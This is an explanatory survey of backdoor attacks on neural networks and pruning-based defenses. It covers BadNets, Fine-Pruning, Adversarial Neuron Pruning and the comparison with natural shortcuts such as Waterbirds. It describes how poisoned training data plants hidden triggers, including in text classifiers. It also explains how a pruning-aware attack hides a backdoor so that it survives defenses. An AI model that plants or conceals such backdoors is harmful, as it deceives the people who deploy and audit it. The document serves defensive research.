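# What pruning planted backdoors shows about pruning natural shortcuts

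## Planted triggers, natural shortcuts and the pruning of units

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker builds into a neural network. The network answers normally unless its input contains a particular pattern, the planted trigger, in which case it gives the answer the attacker chose. Since 2018 researchers have tried to remove backdoors by pruning, which means looking for the parts of the network that respond to the trigger and switching them off.

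Networks also learn bad rules without an attacker. A classifier that has mostly seen ducks on ponds may learn to recognize the pond instead of the duck. The pond is then a natural shortcut, a feature nobody planted that predicts the label in the training data but isn't a valid reason for it. Natural shortcuts are hard to study because nobody has a full list of them. With a backdoor, the researcher usually planted the trigger, knows what it looks like, and can check whether a repair has worked. Backdoors are therefore convenient for testing whether a bad rule can be removed from a network, provided the two kinds of rule are similar enough for the results to apply to natural shortcuts.

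### How poisoned examples create a backdoor

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the network reproduces the labels on a set of examples. It doesn't check why an answer is right. Suppose an attacker adds photographs to the training set of a road-sign classifier. The photographs show many kinds of signs, each with the same small yellow sticker, and are all labeled "speed limit". Because the sticker predicts the label perfectly in these photographs and the sign's shape doesn't help, training strengthens whatever weights detect the sticker and connect it to "speed limit". The other photographs have no sticker, and the network learns road signs from them in the usual way.

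*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) reports a narrower version of this experiment, in which only stop signs changed class. The classifier sorted American road signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings, and the researchers tried three stickers, each about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a bomb and a flower. The backdoored networks classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of stickered stop signs, respectively, as speed limits. Their average accuracy on ordinary photographs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a network trained without a backdoor, so a customer who tested them on such photographs would have had little reason for suspicion. The researchers also put a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and a backdoored network labeled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence.

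Nearly all later work reports the same two measures. Clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs, meaning those without the trigger, that the network classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the network assigns to the attacker's class. An attacker wants both to be high, while a defender wants to lower the attack success rate without losing much clean accuracy.

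### How a natural shortcut arises

The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The network must classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

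A standard image network, trained in the ordinary way, reached 97.3% average accuracy on new images. Its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the combination of bird type and background it classified least accurately, was 60.0%. The average is still high because it weights each combination by its share of the training set, and waterbirds on land make up only about 1% of that set. The network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 exceptions, probably because it memorized the exceptions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024), a survey of the field, describes this as common in very large networks, which can store the examples that contradict a shortcut and still use the shortcut for everything else.

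Waterbirds is only partly natural. Real waterbirds do spend their time near water, but the researchers chose the 95% figure. Some of the labels are also wrong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) repeats an earlier finding that three of the "waterbird" species are landbirds. In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) list shortcuts that nobody arranged: watermarks in photo collections, colored band-aids in skin-cancer images and tokens in the X-rays of a pneumonia dataset. They also found that one network's output for "Siberian husky" was high for pictures with a snowy background.

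A network can learn to use the background even when the bird is clearly visible. Steinmann and colleagues point out that the training task never specifies how to solve the problem. The network receives images and labels, but no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird. If the background is easier to learn than the bird, or is a less noisy predictor of the label, training tends to favor it.

### Units, and what deleting one does

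A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds them up together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The resulting number is the neuron's activation. In the notation of Gu and colleagues, the activations of layer $i$ are

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

where $w_i$ are the weights, $b_i$ the constants and $\phi$ the nonlinear function. In the convolutional layers of an image network, neurons come in channels. All the neurons in one channel apply the same small filter at different places in the image, so the channel as a whole produces a map of where some pattern occurs. A unit, from here on, is one neuron or one such channel. As a rough guide, its activation measures how much evidence it has found for the thing it detects.

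Pruning a unit means setting its output to zero in a trained network. If unit $j$, with output $a_j$, feeds unit $k$ through the weight $w_{kj}$, then pruning $j$ removes the term $w_{kj}a_j$ from $k$'s sum. This changes nothing on inputs where $a_j$ was already zero, but when $a_j$ was large, the effect can spread through every later layer. Soft pruning scales the output down instead of setting it to zero.

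The ideal unit to prune would be strongly active when the trigger is present and silent the rest of the time. Gu and colleagues found units much like this. They averaged the activations in the last convolutional layer over clean images and over images with the sticker, then subtracted one average from the other. Three groups of neurons were active only when the sticker was present, and the sticker did not affect the rest. A dormant unit is one that is hardly active on clean data. The trigger-activated change is how much a unit's activation changes when someone adds the trigger to an input. The neurons in the three groups were dormant and had a large trigger-activated change, which made them close to ideal for a defender to prune.

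Pruning is harder when the network uses the same units for both the trigger and valid features, which is called entanglement. Deleting such a unit weakens the backdoor but also makes the network worse at its ordinary task. An attacker who knows which defense will be used can try to cause entanglement deliberately. An attack designed with knowledge of the defense is called an adaptive attack. A backdoor can also return after a defense seemed to have repaired the network, which is called reactivation.

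Backdoors can persist even without such efforts. Gu and colleagues took their American sign network, kept its convolutional layers and retrained the remaining layers on clean Swedish signs. The trigger neurons still fired. Accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on stickered ones. That is a drop of about 13 points, compared with 2.5 points for a network trained without the backdoor.

### The trigger as an artificial shortcut

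Several authors have argued that a backdoor is a shortcut made on purpose. Steinmann and colleagues make this argument most carefully. They divide the features of an input into those relevant to the task and those irrelevant to it. A correlation between an irrelevant feature and the label is spurious, and a shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation.

On this account, some spurious correlations exist in the world, like the one between waterbirds and water, and others come from how people collected the data. For example, if only the waterbird photographs happen to carry a photographer's signature, the signature predicts the label in that dataset and nowhere else. Most correlations of the second kind are accidental, but an attacker can also create one deliberately. Steinmann and colleagues describe a trigger as an adversarial feature that the attacker adds to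 the input, and they say that poisoning induces a spurious correlation between the trigger and the target class. They conclude that defenses against backdoors might also work on shortcuts.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, put the same claim in terms of probabilities. In the poisoned training set, the label is the attacker's class $y_t$ whenever the trigger $Z$ is present:

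$$P(Y = y_t \mid Z \neq 0, \text{poisoned data}) = 1$$

In the real world, the trigger is unrelated to the label. Researchers who study distribution shift call a feature spurious when its relation to the label holds in training but breaks afterwards, and Liu and colleagues call the trigger "precisely a spurious feature" of the poisoned input. The definition also covers attacks that change no labels, where the attacker adds the trigger only to examples already in the target class. The survey notes that the research communities studying backdoors and spurious correlations have mostly ignored each other, and it proposes that they share methods. For instance, backdoor defenders look for telltale patterns in activations and training losses, and people who study spurious correlations could look for similar ones.

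*Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022) already describes backdoors as shortcuts that an adversary inserts intentionally, and adds that a model's owner can plant one as a watermark to prove ownership. Conversely, *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) treats trigger-like weaknesses in cleanly trained code models as a form of shortcut learning. A proof discussed under "Triggers that nobody planted" shows that, without further assumptions, nothing in the training data distinguishes a trigger from a natural feature.

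This seems right as an account of the data, but pruning removes units, and the equation above doesn't specify where in the network the rule is stored. Two features could have the same statistical relation to the label while one occupies a handful of dormant neurons and the other is spread over half a layer. *Be Persistent* (2024) used a technique from topology to compare networks under various backdoor attacks. Almost all the attacks left a detectable signature, as two other shortcut-related problems had. This is some evidence from inside the network, but a defender can't tell which units to delete from a signature of the network's overall structure.

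### Shortcut methods against backdoors

Borrowing in the other direction has already produced results, mostly on text. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, took a statistic that language researchers use to find spurious words and turned it into a filter for poisoned sentences. For a word $a$ and a label $y$ it is

$$z = \frac{\hat{p}(y \mid a) - p(y)}{\sqrt{p(y)\,(1 - p(y))/n}}$$

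where $\hat{p}(y \mid a)$ is the share of sentences containing the word that carry the label, $p(y)$ is the label's overall share, and $n$ is the number of sentences containing the word. Take a set of film reviews, half of them negative. A word that occurs in 100 reviews, 60 of them negative, gets a score of 2. A trigger word that occurs in 100 reviews, all labeled negative, gets 10. He and colleagues computed such scores for words and for grammatical structures, threw out every training sentence that contained an extreme outlier, and trained on the rest.

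On film reviews with 20% of the training data poisoned, the filter cut the attack success rate of rare-word triggers from 100% to 9.0%. A network trained on unpoisoned reviews also gets 9.0% of those inputs wrong, so the rate could not reasonably go lower. The filter was less effective against triggers that consist of a sentence structure, where the rate fell from 95.9% to 29.7%, compared with 16.9% for the unpoisoned network. On a set of news articles, the filter caught about 92% of the examples poisoned with sentence-structure triggers, but the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time because the poisoned examples it missed, roughly 2% of the training data, were enough. The filter also discarded between 17% and 27% of the clean film reviews, though this barely reduced clean accuracy.

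This is good evidence that triggers and spurious words are related. But they also seem to differ in strength, because the filter works only if triggers correlate with labels far more strongly than ordinary words do. *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (2021) found the same gap when it added a punctuation trigger to 10% of the training examples in one class. The trigger's statistical association with the label was much stronger than that of any natural shortcut in the data. A filter set to catch outliers of that size would probably miss many natural shortcuts.

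*From Shortcuts to Triggers* (2023) deals with another difference between natural shortcuts and planted triggers, which is whether the labels are correct. It uses an existing technique that trains a deliberately weak model alongside the main one and combines their predictions during training. The weak model learns the easy rule, so the main model gains little from learning it too. That is enough for natural shortcuts, where a duck on a pond is correctly labeled a waterbird. But a stickered stop sign labeled "speed limit" is mislabeled, so the main model also has to avoid learning from the wrong label, which requires an extra step.

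The defense in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) adds a side branch to the network during training, lets the branch capture the backdoor, and then prunes the branch, all without additional data. Deletion is straightforward because the designers decided in advance where the bad rule should go, whereas someone who receives a finished network has to find it first.

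### Where the comparison may break down

| | Planted trigger | Natural shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the feature? | An attacker | Nobody; it comes from the world or from the way people collected the data |
| How often does it occur in training? | Usually in a minority of examples: 10% was enough for the digit classifier of Gu and colleagues, and He and colleagues tested 1% to 20% | Often in most of a class: 95% of waterbirds are on water |
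| Do clean data exist? | Yes; ordinary inputs lack the trigger | Sometimes, but few: 56 waterbirds on land |
| Is the feature ever useful? | No, outside the poisoned data it says nothing about the label | Often; a bird on a lake really is more likely to be a waterbird |
| Does anyone adapt to the defense? | The attacker may | No |
| What counts as success? | A low attack success rate, with clean accuracy intact | A high worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy intact |

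The difference in frequency affects how a defender can find the units. The trigger neurons of Gu and colleagues were easy to spot because they were inactive on ordinary images. A unit that detects water would probably never look dormant if water is behind 95% of waterbirds. Some natural shortcuts are rare, though. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) added a small pattern to between 1 and 5,000 training images of one class and found that networks learn rare correlations too. Perhaps only the rare natural shortcuts behave like triggers.

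Most pruning methods need clean data, meaning examples without the unwanted feature, if only to check what deleting a unit has broken. This is a practical problem, and it is unclear whether 56 images would be enough.

A sticker planted as a trigger has nothing to do with road signs, so a network could in principle keep it in separate units. Water has a lot to do with waterbirds, so natural shortcuts like it may normally be entangled with useful features, and pruning them may do more damage to the network as a result. This might be offset because no adversary is trying to hide the background among the useful features, but ordinary training might produce the same mixture anyway.

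The two measures of success also have different requirements. A backdoored network has high clean accuracy, so it must already contain a working rule for telling road signs apart, and a defender only has to remove the rule that responds to the trigger. The Waterbirds network, however, may have no way to recognize the bird once somebody deletes the units that respond to water.

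## Pruning units that stay silent on clean data: Fine-Pruning, 2018

An obvious defense against the trigger neurons that Gu and colleagues found in their road-sign network is to delete any neurons that stay silent on ordinary inputs. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) developed and tested this defense in *Fine-Pruning*. Dolan-Gavitt and Garg had also co-written the 2017 road-sign paper.

Fine-Pruning considers a customer who pays an outside company to train a network. The company controls the training data, the training procedure and the final weights, so it can plant any backdoor. The customer has kept back some clean examples that the company has never seen, which she would normally use to check the network's accuracy. She doesn't know whether the network has a backdoor or what the trigger would look like.

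### Spare capacity

A backdoored network performs its ordinary task about as well as a clean one and also recognizes the trigger. Liu and colleagues infer that it must have had spare capacity. They hypothesize that the ordinary task leaves some units unused and that training on poisoned examples turns these units into trigger detectors. They repeated the earlier activation measurements on a face-recognition network and a speech-recognition network, and found units in both that were dormant on clean inputs and active on triggered ones.

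*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) later made part of this idea precise for problems with two classes. It defines "memorization capacity" as the number of separate sets of inputs, all absent from the normal data, that a type of classifier could label in any way while still labeling the normal data correctly. In this setting, a backdoor attack can succeed if and only if the memorization capacity is above zero.

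A linear classifier is a simple example. It multiplies each coordinate of the input by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the input by whether the sum is positive. Suppose the inputs have three coordinates and the third is always zero in normal data. The third weight then has no effect on any normal input, so it can be set so that the classifier responds to a trigger that changes the third coordinate.

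The theorem is good support for the claim that a backdoor needs spare capacity. But this capacity is a property of the whole type of classifier, and the theorem doesn't show that it is in dormant units. Pruning depends on the capacity being there, which has to be tested by experiment.

### The dormancy rule

The defender runs the network on her $n$ clean inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and computes the mean activation of each unit $j$:

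$$\bar{a}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_j(x_i)$$

She deletes the unit with the lowest mean, measures clean accuracy, and repeats with the next lowest until clean accuracy falls below a limit she set beforehand. This only requires running the network, which takes much less computation than training it.

Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer, reasoning that later layers represent features more sparsely, so each deletion there has a larger effect on the network's behavior. Earlier work on backdoors gives some support for this choice. Gu and colleagues found filters dedicated to the trigger in the first layer of a digit classifier, but in their road-sign networks they found dedicated units only in the last convolutional layer. They suspected this was because signs and stickers occurred at many sizes and angles, so the network had to build up its sticker detector over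 several layers.

Liu and colleagues saw roughly three phases of pruning. The first deletions changed nothing, because neither clean nor triggered inputs activated those units. The next deletions removed units that only triggered inputs activated, so the attack success rate fell while clean accuracy did not change. Pruning then removed units that clean inputs activated, so clean accuracy began to drop and the defender stopped.

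The defender has no triggered inputs to test, so she can't observe the middle phase. She only notices the last phase, when clean accuracy starts to fall, and has to take that as a sign that the backdoor units are already gone. This works if the backdoor units have lower mean activations on clean data than the units that the ordinary task needs. In the three networks that Liu and colleagues tested, the attack success rate fell sharply once they had deleted between 68% and 82% of the units in the layer, while clean accuracy was still close to its original level.

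### Faces, spoken digits and road signs

The face-recognition network had to identify 1,283 people from 100 images each. The trigger was a particular pair of sunglasses, and the network identified anyone wearing them as one person the attacker had chosen. To plant the backdoor, Liu and colleagues added the sunglasses to images of 180 people and changed the labels. The network then had 97.8% clean accuracy and a 100% attack success rate.

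The speech network recognized spoken digits, and the trigger was a noise pattern added to the recording. The wrong answer depended on the digit spoken, so a triggered "three" became a "four" and a triggered "nine" became a "zero". The network assigned 77% of triggered recordings to the next digit, which is the attack success rate. Clean accuracy was 99%. The dataset was small, with 3,000 clean training recordings and 300 poisoned ones.

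The traffic-sign attack, which used a Post-it note as the trigger, was untargeted. Any wrong class counted as a success, whereas the other two attacks had to produce a particular wrong answer. Liu and colleagues also defined its success rate differently, as the proportional loss of accuracy:

$$\text{attack success rate} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{triggered}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $A_{\text{triggered}}$ and $A_{\text{clean}}$ are the accuracies on signs with and without the note. The backdoored network classified 85% of clean signs correctly and had a success rate of 99.2%, which means that it got fewer than 1% of the triggered signs right.

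Under this definition, even a network without a backdoor can have an attack success rate above zero. When Gu and colleagues added the sticker in the 2017 experiments, the accuracy of one such road-sign network fell from 90.0% to 82.0%, which the formula would count as an attack success rate of about 9%. The traffic-sign figures are therefore not comparable with the other two.

Liu and colleagues then pruned all three networks, stopping once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%. The attack success rate fell from 99% to 0% on faces, from 77% to 13% on speech and from 98% to 35% on traffic signs. The pruned traffic-sign network was still about a third less accurate when the note was present.

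### An attack that survives pruning

The dormancy rule is simple enough for an attacker to anticipate, so Liu and colleagues built an attack to evade it, called the pruning-aware attack. In the resulting networks, clean and triggered inputs activated the same few units. In the face network, about 84% of the units in the last convolutional layer were dormant on both kinds of input. In the speech and traffic-sign networks, only 3% to 15% of the units were active.

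Without pruning, this attack performed much like the original. Clean accuracy was about the same on faces and speech and about three points lower on traffic signs. Attack success rates were also similar, except on traffic signs, where the rate was 90% instead of 99%.

Pruning now began with the large dormant majority of units, which served as decoys, so removing them had no effect on the backdoor. Once pruning reached active units, it damaged the ordinary task at least as quickly as it weakened the attack. On faces, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time the backdoor failed. On speech, clean accuracy and attack success both declined gradually, and bringing the attack success rate down to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% under the original attack. On traffic signs, the attack success rate stayed high however far the pruning went.

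Liu and colleagues suggest that a unit used for clean images could also signal the trigger, which would be encoded in how strongly units are active instead of in which units are active. The networks used the ReLU, a common nonlinear function that turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so an activation can take any value from zero upwards. Suppose a unit has an activation of 2 on ordinary faces and 9 on faces with the sunglasses. A unit in the next layer that subtracts 5 and applies the ReLU will output 0 for the ordinary faces and 4 for the faces with sunglasses. That second unit can then detect the trigger even though the first is active on every clean image.

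The other possibility they mention is that the trigger suppresses units that are normally active, and later layers respond to the drop in activation. A suppressed unit would have a high mean activation on clean data, so the rule would delete it late or never. Liu and colleagues don't establish which mechanism operated in their networks, but in both cases a unit's mean activation on clean data gives the defender no information about its role in the backdoor.

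### Why fine-tuning alone misses dormant units

A defender with some computing power can also fine-tune the network, which means continuing to train it on her clean examples. Fine-tuning takes small steps because the weights should already be nearly right, and it takes far less computation than starting again. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned AlexNet, the network behind the speech task, in less than an hour, whereas training it from scratch can take more than six days.

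They had a clear reason to expect fine-tuning to fail against the original attack. Training changes each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much the network's error $L$ would change if the weight changed slightly. For the weight $w_{kj}$ that connects unit $j$ to unit $k$, the gradient on a single input is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{kj}} = \delta_k \, a_j$$

where $\delta_k$ is the sensitivity of the error to unit $k$'s sum and $a_j$ is unit $j$'s activation. If unit $j$ is dormant on every clean input, then $a_j = 0$ and the gradient is zero every time. The weights leading into unit $j$ don't move either, because its sum is negative and the ReLU returns zero whether or not the sum shifts a little. Fine-tuning therefore leaves the trigger detector as it was.

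Fine-Pruning first prunes by the dormancy rule and then fine-tunes what is left. Against the original attack, pruning removes the backdoor units and fine-tuning repairs the damage to clean accuracy. Against the pruning-aware attack, pruning removes only the decoys. But the backdoor now sits in units that clean inputs activate, so their gradients are no longer zero and fine-tuning can change them. The attacker therefore seems unable to evade both steps.

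The results from 2018 were as follows. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then the attack success rate, in percent.

| Task | Attack | No defense | Fine-tuning only | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Original | 97.8 / 100 | 97.8 / 0 | 97.8 / 0 |
| Faces | Pruning-aware | 97.4 / 99.8 | 97.8 / 0 | 97.7 / 0 |
| Speech | Original | 99.0 / 77.0 | 99.0 / 43.5 | 98.8 / 2.0 |
| Speech | Pruning-aware | 98.8 / 78.0 | 98.8 / 52.0 | 98.6 / 0 |
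| Traffic signs (untargeted) | Original | 84.9 / 99.1 | 85.7 / 92.1 | 87.3 / 28.8 |
| Traffic signs (untargeted) | Pruning-aware | 82.0 / 89.9 | 87.2 / 41.9 | 87.4 / 36.6 |

Fine-Pruning cut the success rate of both targeted attacks to 2% or less, whichever version the attacker used, and lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points. It was only partly effective against the untargeted attack on traffic signs, where the two versions still succeeded 28.8% and 36.6% of the time. Liu and colleagues point out that untargeted attacks are easier because any misclassification counts as a success.

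They also treat the contest as a game in which the defender's score is clean accuracy minus the attack success rate. On speech, fine-tuning scores 0.555 against the original attack and 0.468 against the pruning-aware one, while Fine-Pruning scores 0.968 and 0.986. They conclude that Fine-Pruning is always the defender's best choice. The table supports this except on faces, where fine-tuning alone matches Fine-Pruning or beats it by a tenth of a point.

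### Does the explanation fit the results?

Two rows of the table don't fit the gradient explanation well. On faces, fine-tuning alone eliminated the original backdoor, even though the backdoor units were supposed to be dormant and therefore unaffected by fine-tuning. Perhaps they were only nearly dormant. A unit with a low average activation can still be active on a few clean images, and any activity produces a gradient that fine-tuning can use to change the unit's weights.

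The speech result for the pruning-aware attack is harder to explain. Clean inputs activated the units that carried the backdoor, so fine-tuning should have repaired them, yet it reduced the attack success rate only from 78% to 52%. Pruning before fine-tuning reduced it to zero, even though pruning was supposed to remove only decoys. Liu and colleagues write that fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning work equally well against this attack, which is roughly true for faces and traffic signs but false for speech.

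Later work suggests that dormancy only partly explains why fine-tuning fails. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, planted a backdoor triggered by a picture blended over the whole image, then fine-tuned the network for 100 passes over 5% of the clean training data. The attack success rate fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%.

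Zhu and colleagues measured the gradients of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer at the start of fine-tuning, and all of them were very small. Units with a large trigger-activated change had gradients much like those of other units. If dormancy were the full explanation, the backdoor units' gradients should have differed from the rest. Zhu and colleagues propose instead that the network already fits the clean data so well that there is hardly any error left to correct, so fine-tuning barely changes the weights.

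Fine-tuning on more clean data doesn't necessarily remove a backdoor. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) tracked the weights of four backdoored networks during fine-tuning on all the clean data available. The error on clean data fell steadily, but the networks stayed in what the paper calls a "backdoor region", where the trigger still worked. Fine-tuning minimizes the error on clean inputs, which can be very low even with the backdoor intact.

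Liu and colleagues anticipated this problem, noting that an attacker could defeat Fine-Pruning by supplying weights close to a solution that works well on clean data but still contains the backdoor. They had no proof that such weights couldn't be found. They suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning, which would strengthen the defense but require more computation. With enough noise, this would amount to training from scratch.

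This may also be how pruning helps on the speech task. A defender who prunes until clean accuracy drops has deleted some working units along with the decoys. The network then makes mistakes on clean inputs, and fine-tuning moves the remaining weights further to correct them. If so, part of the benefit of pruning comes from the damage it does, not from which units it removes. Liu and colleagues didn't test this, but comparing their rule with deleting random active units would have helped.

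*Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on clean data, used to recover accuracy after pruning, can unintentionally bring the backdoor back.

### What the repair costs

The loss can be much larger than the reported maximum of 0.2 points when the defender has little clean data. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, applied Fine-Pruning to networks that had no backdoor, using standard sets of small photographs. Accuracy fell by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points when she had all of it. Since there was no backdoor to remove, the procedure itself caused these losses.

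Clean accuracy in the traffic-sign rows rose from 84.9% to 87.3% after Fine-Pruning, but the gain may have come from further training rather than from removing the backdoor. Xu and colleagues tested fine-tuning and two defenses that include it, one of them Fine-Pruning, on networks without backdoors. When the networks had been trained without the usual final reduction in step size, these methods raised accuracy by an average of 1.84 points. With the usual reduction, they lowered it by 0.78 points. The traffic-sign network may likewise not have been fully trained. Fine-tuning alone raised its accuracy too, by more than five points in the pruning-aware case.

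The 2018 experiments used only convolutional networks with ReLU activations, and Liu and colleagues warned that their defense might not work on other designs. They tested it against three backdoors, and it did less well in later independent tests against a wider range of attacks (see "Pruning units that are fragile or over-sensitive").

### Two assumptions behind the rule

The dormancy rule assumes that the defender's data lack the trigger. If some inputs contain it, the backdoor units are no longer silent. For example, a unit with an activation of 10 on triggered inputs and 0 on all others has a mean activation of 0.3 when 3% of the inputs are triggered, which may rank it above many harmless units. If the triggered inputs also carry the attacker's labels, fine-tuning will reinforce the backdoor.

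This assumption is reasonable for the customer in the 2018 scenario, because she collected her own examples and never showed them to the attacker. It is much less safe for someone who only has data from the internet or a vendor. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, tested how well two other defenses work when the supposedly clean set is contaminated. Both defenses retrain the network on clean images, some of which carry a reconstructed trigger, so that it unlearns the association between the trigger and the attacker's class.

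With 1,000 clean road-sign images, the first defense, Neural Cleanse, reduced the attack success rate from 97.4% to 18.8%. When 30 of those images were poisoned, it reduced the rate only to 62.7%. The second, I-BAU, reached 12.6% with clean images and 81.8% when eight were poisoned. Zeng and colleagues didn't test Fine-Pruning, which may be more or less sensitive to poisoned images than these two. They also found that neither people nor existing software could reliably pick out a clean set from poisoned data. People did well, though not perfectly, when the attacker had changed the labels, but little better than chance when the attacker had only altered the images. Clean examples are also scarce for natural shortcuts, as discussed in "The same kind of pruning applied to natural shortcuts."

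The rule also assumes that the trigger has its own units. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, trace this idea to the original work on backdoors, which supposed that some parts of a network come to serve the main task and others the backdoor. The pruning-aware attack shows that an attacker can deliberately violate this assumption. That might seem to be a problem only for people who face a determined adversary.

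In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, Veldanda and Garg (2020) found that Fine-Pruning can fail when ordinary training settings change. Garg had co-written Fine-Pruning, and the test used the same sunglasses trigger on faces. They varied settings such as the learning rate, batch size and initial weights, and found networks in which clean inputs also activated the backdoor units. Fine-Pruning reduced the attack success rate of one such network only from 99.98% to 95.97%.

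Veldanda and Garg also tried Fine-Pruning on eight other backdoors, and only one of the nine had an attack success rate below 20% afterward. They had searched for settings that made the attacks effective, so these figures don't measure how often entanglement arises in a typical training run. But none of the settings in the sunglasses experiment was designed to hide a backdoor from pruning. The separate units that Liu and colleagues saw in 2018 resulted partly from how they happened to train their networks.

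## Pruning units that are fragile or over-sensitive

Fine-Pruning ranks units by their mean activation on clean data, which doesn't help find backdoor units that are also active on clean data. Later defenses rank units by other properties, such as fragility (how easily a small change to a unit's weights makes the whole network fail) and sensitivity (how strongly a unit could respond to a small change in the image). Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 32-pixel-wide photographs in ten classes, and ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network.

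### Disturbing the weights

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, noticed that backdoored networks break more easily than clean ones when someone tampers with their weights. Take a unit $k$ with incoming weights $w_k$ and constant $b_k$, and let $a$ be the activations of the previous layer. They changed the weights by a proportion $\delta_k$ and the constant by a proportion $\xi_k$, so that the unit's activation became

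$$a_k = \phi\big((1+\delta_k)\, w_k \cdot a + (1+\xi_k)\, b_k\big)$$

They did this to all $n$ units at once, allowed no change larger than a budget $\epsilon$, and searched for the changes that most increased the error $L$ on clean images:

$$\max_{\delta,\,\xi \in [-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n} L\big((1+\delta)\odot w,\; (1+\xi)\odot b\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each unit's weights are multiplied by that unit's own factor.

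Wu and Wang compared a clean network with two backdoored networks in which the attacker's class was "airplane". With the same budget, the backdoored networks always made more errors than the clean one. They misclassified most of these images as "airplane", although none of the images contained a trigger, whereas the clean network's errors were mainly predictions of other classes.

The fragility seems to come from the backdoor rather than from unequal class sizes. Relabeling poisoned images as airplanes had left 7,250 training images in that class and 4,750 in each of the others. Wu and Wang trained a clean network on equally unbalanced data, and it was hardly more fragile than the ordinary clean network. A backdoored network trained on classes of equal size was still fragile.

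Their explanation starts from the dormant units reported in 2018. Suppose a trigger detector has a weighted sum of 3 on a clean image and a constant of −3.5. The total is −0.5, so the ReLU returns zero. If the weights grow by 40% and the constant shrinks by 40%, the total becomes 4.2 − 2.1 = 2.1, and the unit fires as if the trigger were there.

The same tampering can also expose a backdoor in units that are active on clean data, which in principle is an advantage over the dormancy rule. In the earlier example, one unit had an activation of 2 on ordinary faces and 9 on faces with sunglasses, and a second unit subtracted 5 from that activation. Increasing both units' weights by 40% and shrinking the second unit's constant by 40% gives 1.4 × 2.8 − 3 = 0.92, so the second unit now fires on ordinary faces.

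### Learning which units to delete

To turn this observation into a defense, Wu and Wang gave every unit a mask value $m_k$ between 0 and 1 that scales its weights. They then looked for the mask that solves

$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n} \Big[\alpha\, L(m \odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha) \max_{\delta,\,\xi \in [-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n} L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\; (1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the masked network's error on clean images. The second is its error on the same images under the worst tampering, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two.

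All mask values start at 1. The defender takes a batch of clean images, picks random changes to the weights, and adjusts those changes one step in the direction that increases the error. She then adjusts the mask to reduce the combined error. She repeats the whole procedure, 2,000 times in the main experiments, then deletes every unit whose mask value is below 0.2 and leaves the others as they were, with no fine-tuning. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 units, so there are few mask values to learn and a small set of images can be enough.

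Wu and Wang tested the defense with 500 clean images against six attacks, including a small checkerboard, a noise pattern blended over the whole image, and triggers that differ from image to image. The average attack success rate fell from 97.6% to 1.2%, and average clean accuracy fell from 94.0% to 92.5%. Fine-Pruning left the attack success rate at 21.3%.

When the defender had 5,000 clean images, the two defenses removed the backdoors almost equally well, with average attack success rates of 1.9% and 2.2%. However, clean accuracy was 93.5% after Adversarial Neuron Pruning and only 86.7% after Fine-Pruning. With only 50 images, Adversarial Neuron Pruning still kept every attack's success rate below 6%, but clean accuracy fell to 87.5%.

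The tampering makes the mask useful. When Wu and Wang learned a mask from clean accuracy alone, none of its values came close to zero. Pruning the units with the lowest values still removed the backdoor eventually, but it also deleted many useful units.

### Fragile units without a backdoor

Clean networks also have fragile units, though these are much less fragile. Wu and Wang suspected that some of the units their method deleted had nothing to do with the backdoor. In one experiment with a budget of 0.4, they searched harder for the worst tampering, using ten steps instead of one. The defense then deleted more units (296 instead of 233), but the blended-noise attack succeeded 31.3% of the time instead of 0.5%. Their explanation is that strong tampering makes so many units look suspicious that the backdoor units no longer stand out.

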